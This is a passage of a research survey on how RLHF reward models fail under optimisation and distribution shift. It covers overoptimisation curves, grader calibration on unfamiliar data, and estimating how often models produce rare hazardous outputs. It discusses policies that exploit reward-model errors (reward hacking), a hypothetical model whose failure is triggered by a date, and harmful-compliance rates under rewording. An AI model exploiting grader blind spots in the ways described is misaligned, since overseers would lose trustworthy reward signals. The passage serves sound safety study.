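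One task had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy soon stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. As a result, the reward model wrongly gave high scores to some places in the outer room. Some of the new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost no reward.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the first policy improved, but new policies trained on the same reward model did worse. This is probably because the comparisons then came mostly from good running, so the reward model had learned little about the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with. The two-room task did not show this trend, and both tasks are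 far simpler than writing text. Still, the two tasks show that a reward model can seem reliable only because the policy trained alongside it never reaches the states where its scores are wrong.

### Two causes behind the same curve

A shortfall in gold score can occur because optimization leaves the region covered by the reference data, or because it selects outputs within that region that the reward model overrates by chance. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) discusses the second effect in data-driven decisions, where it is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

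Gao and colleagues worked out what selection would do by itself in a simple case. Suppose the score is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normal with mean zero. Then the expected true reward of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the standard deviation of the error is half that of the true reward, a response that scores 3 points above average is really 2.4 points better, or 0.8 of the difference in score. The true reward is always lower than the score, but it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in their curves to responses unlike those in the training data. They did not test this by measuring the reward model's accuracy on such responses.

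The effect of optimization on the true reward depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection with independent errors from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, and the true reward never rose significantly above its starting level for any N up to 65,536. The reward model's accuracy did not change as N grew, so a flat curve of gold-model reward does not by itself prove that the policy has left the region covered by the reference data.

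*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumption of normal errors to express the true reward as a fixed fraction of the score. If random errors were the only cause, the unmatched share of the gain would therefore stay constant throughout training. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, which normal random errors cannot explain.

Their best-of-64 results look more like selection. Best-of-64 cannot make any response more than 64 times as likely, and training the reward model on more labels of the same kind cut the average unmatched share from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Reinforcement learning also produced new behaviour. In the run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, headings, lists and other formatting came to account for 35% of the unmatched gain, whereas best-of-N showed no such effect.

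The two causes have different remedies. More labels on the reference model's responses reduce random errors, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data of this kind may not lead standard RLHF to the best policy. New labels on the current policy's responses address the shift directly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of labelling and training in a gold-model experiment. They reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

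None of these experiments separates the causes completely.

### What a learned gold model cannot show

A gold model also has a covered region, and a policy that moves far enough will leave it. For the riddle about holes, for example, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge". The experiment defines quality by the gold model's score, so the pothole answer counts as the better one.

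The more serious problem is errors that both models share. In the original experiment, the gold model, the reward models and the policies all came from the GPT-3 family. The experiment understates the damage if the gold model and the reward model overrate the same answers, because both scores then rise. If the gold model marks down good but unfamiliar answers, the damage is overstated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between graders cannot expose mistakes that all of them make. Training the second model on separate data does not solve this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found that checking decisions with a separately trained model can report gains that do not exist, even with data from a randomised trial.

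Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve and could not make it fall while the other curve rises. They are right, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. Raychev and colleagues ran a more direct check by having a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training at their gold peaks. The kind that the gold model favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its gold peak had the same opening line, which few readers would consider good writing.

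Average gold scores also barely reflect rare failures. If one in 10,000 of a policy's responses is terrible, the average changes by at most a ten-thousandth of the scale, which is too small to see in any of these curves.

Some evidence suggests that the rise and fall is not an artefact of using gold models. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on human preferences and on simulated ones. With human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With simulated preferences, they fell only after the researchers made the simulated annotators less consistent, and the researchers suspect that variability in human labels partly caused the fall. Experiments in which one gold model gives perfectly consistent labels may therefore understate how many errors a reward model learns from human labels.

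## Direct measurements of accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Researchers can test a grader more simply by keeping it fixed, giving it prompts or responses unlike its training data, and counting how often it is right. In the previous section's experiments, training changed the policy's responses and exploited the grader's errors at the same time. Here no optimiser is searching for those errors, so the test separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of selection. Unfamiliar material is often harder as well, so lower accuracy may partly reflect difficulty.

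The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The other measure is calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a score difference of 1.5 into a confidence of 82%, so a calibrated reward model is right in 82% of the comparisons where its scores differ by that much.

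Researchers usually summarise calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the $n$ comparisons into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{confidence}_m - \mathrm{accuracy}_m\big|$$

Suppose a grader reports 90% confidence in 60 of 100 comparisons and gets 45 of those right, or 75%. It reports 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60%. Only the first group has a gap between confidence and accuracy, so the grader's ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. A low ECE does not make a grader useful, because one that always reports 50% and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

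### Scrambled words and borrowed datasets

Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) ran an early test that changed prompts and responses separately, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of human comparisons between summaries. They randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompt, the responses or both, at steadily higher rates. At a rate of 50%, a plain sentence about saving a relationship contained words like "calcareous" and was barely readable.

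Damaging either the prompts or the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy, but damaging the responses lowered it more. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected and hardly affected calibration. With damaged responses, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident about responses that were only mildly unusual. Under heavy damage its confidence fell too, and it became better calibrated than on undamaged text.

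The difference in accuracy between unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses is partly due to how accuracy is measured, because any error that an unfamiliar prompt adds equally to both scores cancels out. Scrambling also makes the labels less reliable, because people might no longer prefer the summary that the labelers chose once half the words in both summaries are random. A reward model that disagrees with the original label is therefore not clearly wrong. Pikus and colleagues do not claim that random words represent other kinds of shift.

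Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used real datasets instead. They trained each reward model on one collection of comparisons and tested it on that collection and five others. Averaged over three language models and three training sets, accuracy was about 77% on the collection used for training and 66% on the others. The table shows some of the results for the smallest model, Gemma-2B.

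| Trained on | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (22,000 comparisons) | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF (115,000) | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback (340,000) | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

Accuracies are best compared within each column, because the test sets differ in difficulty. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an early version of Claude, reward models trained on another collection scored 12 to 16 points lower than the one trained on HH-RLHF itself. On Chatbot Arena, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena itself. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger and takes its prompts from many sources, so it probably varies more of the features that matter in other collections. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled the other two, and they may disagree about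 what makes a good answer, so some of the losses may not be due to coverage.

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to test implicit reward models, whose scores are derived from a policy trained with DPO. These were as accurate as ordinary reward models on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data they averaged about 63% accuracy, compared with 66% for ordinary models. Ordinary models were more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data. They were also more accurate when the researchers changed only the responses, by having Llama 3 models answer UltraFeedback prompts, and when they replaced Reddit posts with news articles but kept the same labelers. One conjecture is that an implicit score depends on how well the model can generate good answers, which is harder than recognising them.

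### New agents and new tasks

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested a grader for multi-step AI agents on a new agent doing familiar tasks and on familiar agents doing a new kind of task. The grader, Precog-RM, is a small network that uses a numerical representation of each action and its result to predict whether an agent's run succeeded. It also receives a few labelled runs for every new task, usually four successes and four failures, so new tasks are less unfamiliar to it than to a reward model that has to score them without examples.

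Gill and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the grader scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. When they trained the grader on one agent's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795. Adding a second agent to the training data raised it to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 the grader reached on agents included in its training data. They attribute the gain to the variety of agents, because the tasks stayed the same. But the larger training pools also contained more runs, which may explain part of the gain.

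The results were different for new kinds of task. The tests used three benchmarks: customer service (τ²-Bench), calling software functions (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). They also included, for comparison, a version of the network with random weights, which received the same labelled runs but no training.

| Tested on | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained only on other benchmarks | Untrained |
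|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.923 | 0.763 to 0.816 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.879 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.807 |
| AgentClinic | 0.793 | 0.617 to 0.623 | 0.678 |

In all nine combinations, training on the wrong benchmarks was worse than not training. A random network preserves much of the information in its input, and the labelled runs are enough to make some use of it. Training discards information that did not help on the old tasks, including some that matters on the new one. Training on all three benchmarks together performed almost as well as training on each one separately, so a developer who knows in advance which tasks will come up can simply train on all of them.

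The grader was also overconfident on new tasks from familiar benchmarks. In one test, a version of it monitored runs in progress and stopped any whose outcome it predicted with at least 80% confidence. Its predictions were correct for 74% of the stopped runs on τ²-Bench and 77% on BFCLv3. With a 90% threshold, they were correct for 84% and 90%, respectively.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

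*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but unfamiliarity explains only part of that drop, because the new test is harder by design and guessing gets only 25%. The language model on which developers build a reward model also affects its accuracy.

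The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. They also used the reward models for best-of-16 sampling from that policy. The table leaves out three deliberately weak reward models. Its last two columns give the average score of the resulting answers on standard tests. The set of tests differs slightly between the two methods.

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
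|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, prompts match (9 models) | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on a Tülu model, other prompts (2) | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, prompts match (3) | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but worst in reinforcement learning. The most accurate reward model in the table, at 72.9, improved the policy's score by only 0.4 points from 54.1 before training. Unfamiliar training prompts also did harm, but less.

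Two of the reward models had the same comparisons and training settings and differed only in the underlying language model, which was Llama 3.1 Instruct for one and Tülu 3 for the other. The Llama-based reward model scored higher on the benchmark (69.4 against 60.0), but the policy it produced scored lower (56.4 against 59.5). Both language models descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to change the results. This supports the earlier point that the covered region depends on the network as well as the data.

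Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-16 can, so we would expect this pattern if the Llama-based reward models were accurate on ordinary Tülu answers and unreliable on answers unlike those. But this explanation remains untested, because Malik and colleagues measured the quality of the trained policies and not the reward models' accuracy on those policies' answers. They did find that the gap remained when they weakened the KL penalty.

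### Calibration while the policy changes

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) provides the best evidence that a grader can stay reliable during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the grader. The grader is based on the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. It reads a solution to a mathematics problem and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They applied a two-parameter correction to these probabilities, which they fitted on 1,024 answers from four other language models and then left unchanged.

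The researchers then used the grader's probability as the reward for training a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 of the policy's answers, the grader's ECE was 0.074, about half that of a judge that used the same language model's next-word probabilities. The grader underestimated the policy's accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, and this gap did not widen during training. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, as much as it did when trained with the answer key. The grader therefore stayed reasonably well calibrated on a new policy's answers as optimisation changed them, though the run was only 100 steps long.

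It coped less well with harder questions. On 1,758 problems that the policy usually got wrong, the average stated probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. A change in the success rate may account for much of this. About 36% of the answers in the calibration set were correct. If the evidence in each answer means the same as before but only 17% are correct, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

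$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36$$

and a stated 50% should really be 27%. On ordinary problems the policy was right much more often than 36% of the time, so the same reasoning predicts that the grader would be too pessimistic there, as it was.

With the correction fitted on mathematics, the grader's ECE was higher on programming answers (0.142) than on general knowledge, instruction-following and science (0.074 to 0.088). Before any correction, only 74% of the programs that the grader rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct. A new correction fitted on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE to 0.090. This made the probabilities more accurate, but it cannot improve how well the grader ranks programs, because a correction of this type never changes their order.

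### Judging single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps. Unfamiliar steps arise because language models differ in how they solve a problem. Small models, for instance, tend to write very short chains of reasoning, so a process reward model trained on their solutions may misjudge the longer ones that large models write.

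*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) tested process reward models on errors in six patterns of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts. The best one scored 68.0, lower than GPT-4o, which was the weakest general language model tested and was only prompted for the task. Some of the reward models did worse than random guessing. Redundant steps were especially hard to catch, perhaps because nothing in them looks wrong.

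By contrast, *RL of Thoughts* (2025) reports that a process reward model trained mainly on mathematics carried over to other subjects. After the second step of a solution, the correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was 0.22 in mathematics, 0.21 in science and 0.20 in common-sense questions. The correlation was only slightly lower outside mathematics, but it was weak in mathematics too, where the scores explain only about 5% of the variation in correctness.

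More varied training data seem to help. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) added about a million reasoning steps from planning problems and found that the reward models judged steps better, both in mathematics and outside it. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a second model to write errors that the process reward model would miss. Solutions selected with the resulting reward model were more accurate than those selected with the strongest alternative, by 3.4 points on average and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar tasks.

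### Rewording and changes of style

*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models by rewording their inputs in ways that should not change the meaning, or at least not the ranking of the answers. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, and in some cases fell significantly below 50%. If the rewording only made the scores random, accuracy would be near 50%, so a lower figure means that the rewording systematically raised the score of the worse answer.

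*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's 28 transformations imitate everyday noise and may not preserve the meaning perfectly. A few of the judgments counted as failures may therefore be reasonable, though that would hardly explain accuracy below chance.

In the reverse problem, the prompt changes which answer is best. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four answers in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each. One answer defines armed robbery in terse legal language and suits a request for a precise definition. Another is chatty and suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order and get half of the pairwise comparisons right.

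The most accurate reward model in *RMGAP*'s results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70%. This model, which *Rufus-Air* used to train its policy, scored 78% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%. A Llama-based model from the same series scored higher on RewardBench 2 (84%) but lower on *RMGAP* (68%).

These results make the 2023 experiment less reassuring. A reward model whose accuracy barely drops on random prompts may be robust to strange prompts, or it may be scoring answers mostly without using the prompt. On most test sets, the better answer is better written and more accurate however the request is worded, so a reward model can ignore the prompt and still score well. Such a model fails on requests where the answer that is usually preferred is wrong.

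### Harder problems and graders that reason first

The strongest reason to expect graders to judge well outside their labelled data is that they start as language models already trained on a large amount of text, so they may need the labels only to learn what to look for. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results on ProcessBench, a set of human-labelled solutions, can be used to test this from easy problems to hard ones. The grader must find the first wrong step in a solution, and scores range from 0 to 1.

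| Grader | School arithmetic | Competition problems (MATH) | Olympiad problems | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.811 | 0.773 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| FuturixAI's grader, 26 billion | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.736 | 0.737 |

FuturixAI's general grader was not trained on labelled steps, unlike the process reward model, which was trained specifically to grade them. The two score equally on school arithmetic, and both do worse as the problems get harder, but the general grader is 8 to 9 points ahead on the hardest sets. Its size may explain the difference, since it is almost four times as large, but using a larger language model is also one way to get more pretrained knowledge.

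A grader that writes out its reasoning should draw on more of that knowledge. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of critic. A critic is a model that estimates how likely a particular policy is to finish a half-written solution correctly. A scalar critic outputs the estimate immediately, whereas a generative critic reasons in words first. The researchers trained both on one set of mathematics problems and measured the mean squared error of their estimates on that set and three others.

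| Test set | Shift, as the paper labels it | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training source) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500, easier problems | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024, harder problems | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52% |
| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all the unfamiliar sets than on the familiar one, though it did not always increase with the size of the shift. Its absolute advantage was largest under the mildest shift. Both critics had lower errors on AIME and GPQA than on their own training source, so these errors do not measure how much harm the shift did. A critic can probably achieve a low error on AIME just by predicting failure most of the time.

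Scalar critics did not improve as their size rose from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but generative ones did. Shan and colleagues argue that a scalar critic's single pass through the network allows too little computation for this task, however large the network is. Pretrained knowledge was not enough by itself. GPT-5, given only a prompt, had an error of 0.129 on familiar problems, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 had little information about the policy whose chance of success it had to predict.

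Critics differ from reward models, and all of these tasks have answers that someone can check. In creative writing, however, the policies that Raychev and colleagues trained with reasoning graders reached lower peaks in most settings than those trained with graders that answer at once, and they lost more of their gains afterwards. They fell by an average of 130 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins) from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for the other policies.

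In the same experiments, training raised one reasoning grader's agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83% on human-written stories. The policy trained against it peaked at a rating of 803 but ended at 501, below the 542 reached with the untrained grader. Training therefore helped on familiar stories, but the advantage disappeared as the policy's stories changed. The matching grader that answered immediately kept its advantage from training.

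### Which shift costs most

Results differ on whether unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses do more harm. For agents, a new kind of task lowered accuracy far more than a new agent did, and FuturixAI's grader likewise handled a new policy better than harder problems or code. But in the 2023 experiment, damaged responses lowered accuracy more than damaged prompts did, and in Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning, mismatched prompts did less harm than a mismatched language model.

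Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally don't change pairwise accuracy, but they do show up in ECE, and can show up in AUROC when it compares answers to different problems. More of the disagreement probably comes from how far the responses shifted. A new agent's ordinary runs are a mild shift, since nobody has trained that agent to score well with the grader. With responses like these, a new kind of task seems to threaten the grader's accuracy more than the response shift does. After long optimisation, the response shift may well become the greater threat, but none of these studies measures a grader's accuracy on responses that have shifted that far.

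The averages are weak evidence about the worst cases. Even if a reward model made no errors on the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2, its error rate on similar prompts could still be about 1 in 600, at 95% confidence. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and that accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-N.

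A grader can also do well on average but poorly when the answers of interest are rare. FuturixAI's grader had an AUROC of 0.956 over all of the policy's answers in the main run, but when only one answer in a group of eight was correct, it ranked that answer first just 59% of the time. Even those correct answers were far more common than a dangerous answer that the reference model writes once in a million tries. Such an answer would almost certainly be missing from all of these test sets, so it would not affect their accuracy figures.

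## Why samples from a reference model contain few hazardous outputs

A hazardous output is one that would do serious harm if someone acted on it, such as working instructions for making a poison. If the reference model rarely produces one, the reward model's training data may contain no examples.

### Counting examples

Suppose a developer collects 300,000 comparisons between fresh responses, or 600,000 responses in all, and one in a million of the reference model's responses is hazardous. The expected number of hazardous responses in the data is 0.6, and the chance that there are none is

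$$(1-0.000001)^{600{,}000} \approx e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

| Hazard rate | Expected number in 600,000 responses | Chance of none | Responses needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | Almost zero | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.6 | 55% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.06 | 94% | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0006 | 99.9% | 3 billion |

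A single example would not help much, because labelers often disagree and its label might be wrong. Hazards also differ from one another, and if 100 unrelated kinds share the rate of one in a million equally, the expected number of examples of each kind is 0.006. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that learning to score a rare event from ordinary samples is therefore itself a rare-event problem.

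A sample with no hazardous responses does not prove that the rate is zero. The highest rate $p$ that is still compatible with $n$ harmless responses, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes such a sample 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of n responses contains no hazardous ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's hazardous output rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 600,000 harmless responses, the limit is 5 in a million. A model with that rate would write 5,000 hazardous outputs a day if it answered a billion prompts a day.

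The problem also has little effect on measured accuracy. If a grader misjudged every hazardous output and nothing else changed, its accuracy would fall by one part in a million on single responses and by about two parts in a million on pairs. A test with 10,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, about 2,000 times the fall in accuracy on pairs. Yet optimisation can make responses this rare more than half of a policy's output, as the earlier example with a KL penalty showed.

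### How often models write harmful answers

How often a reference model produces hazardous outputs depends on how often prompts ask for something dangerous and how often the model complies. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the model complies with one in 1,000 of those, one sample in a million is hazardous. Developers can raise the share of dangerous prompts by writing some themselves, but that does not make the model more likely to comply with each one.

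*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models comply with harmful requests. The researchers took 313 such requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training), and drew 10,000 answers to each from five safety-trained open models. A language model fine-tuned as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they generated one greedy answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token.

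| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

82% of the requests produced no harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B in 10,000 tries. A preference dataset with a handful of Olmo's answers per prompt would probably contain very few harmful ones, even if every prompt asked for something harmful. Small samples can also rank models incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

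These models had already been through safety training, and a reference model from an earlier stage would probably comply more often. But "harmful" here includes answers much milder than a hazardous output. One answer counted as harmful warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then offered general steps for educational purposes. Seriously dangerous answers are presumably rarer than the table suggests.

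The rates also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to trick the target model, but the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimate went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

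The first of those figures is far too small to check, and picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the change. But direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers sampled for each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. A developer who has measured a very low rate on one set of prompts therefore has little assurance that the rate stays low when the same questions are reworded, a mild form of prompt shift.

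### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability without waiting for the event to occur at its natural rate. The researcher samples from a second model, called the proposal, which produces the event more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the model being tested, $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The probability of harm is then

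$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[h(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

This is the same reweighting that produced the bound on a reward model's error. It requires shared support, meaning the proposal must give some probability to every harmful response the tested model can produce.

Suppose the reference model produces a harmful response with probability one in a million, and the proposal produces the same harmful responses, in the same proportions, 10% of the time. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.00001. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 100 of them, so the estimate is about $100 \times 0.00001 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million, with a relative error of roughly 10%. Sampling directly from the reference model would take about 100 million responses to reach the same precision.

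The method can fail badly when the proposal covers only some of the ways to cause harm. Suppose half of the tested model's harmful responses are of a second kind, which the proposal and the tested model each produce in 5 of every 10 million responses. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will miss this kind and give an estimate that is half the true value. About one run in 2,000 will include such a response, with a weight of 1, and give an estimate about a thousand times too high. Almost any single run is therefore misleading, even though the average over many runs is exactly right. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. If the proposal could never produce the second kind, the average would be wrong too, and more samples would not correct it.

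Angell and colleagues used altered versions of each tested model as proposal distributions, blending them with the original so that any output the original could produce could also be sampled from the blend. They matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

The check is weak for the rarest harms because the reference values came from only 10,000 direct samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. If the true probability for a request is 1 in 100,000, the samples have about a 10% chance of including a harmful answer, and when they do, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. The experiment therefore supports the method for probabilities around 1 in 10,000 but provides little evidence for probabilities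 around 1 in 1,000,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues studied even rarer events, with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained the proposal with a signal that measures progress towards the event, so they did not need to find examples of it first. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that consist of a chosen token appearing in the text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for such rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. The larger of the two models they tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking hundreds of events requires a lot of sampling.

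### Estimating an event that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple illustration. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually large, and each is large 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if one underlying cause made all 20 features large together, the true probability could be as high as 1%.

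ARC cares about such small probabilities mainly because they may grow. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then would almost never trigger the failure, but it would be common from 2032 onwards.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a given token would be small models' most probable next token on random inputs from a specified distribution. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to find the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

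"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling over inputs with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations. This method assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat direct sampling.

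However, the ranking depends on how researchers penalise errors, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed on the same data. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$ is

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1$$

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. A developer assessing a real risk would not have those probabilities.

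Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the two penalties were about equal, their estimator did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them.

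For a safety decision, a false zero is the worst of these errors, because a developer could mistake it for evidence that the hazard does not exist. The finer comparisons are less certain at the lowest probabilities, because a "true" probability of one in a billion was estimated from about four occurrences and has a relative standard error of 48%. All three models had four layers or fewer.

ARC's approach has advanced since, but mostly on simpler problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), one researcher's account, describes a leading result, an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic neural network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Extending such methods to trained models and to the inputs that real users send remains unsolved.

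### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than anyone has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores were, and extended the line to make the forecast.

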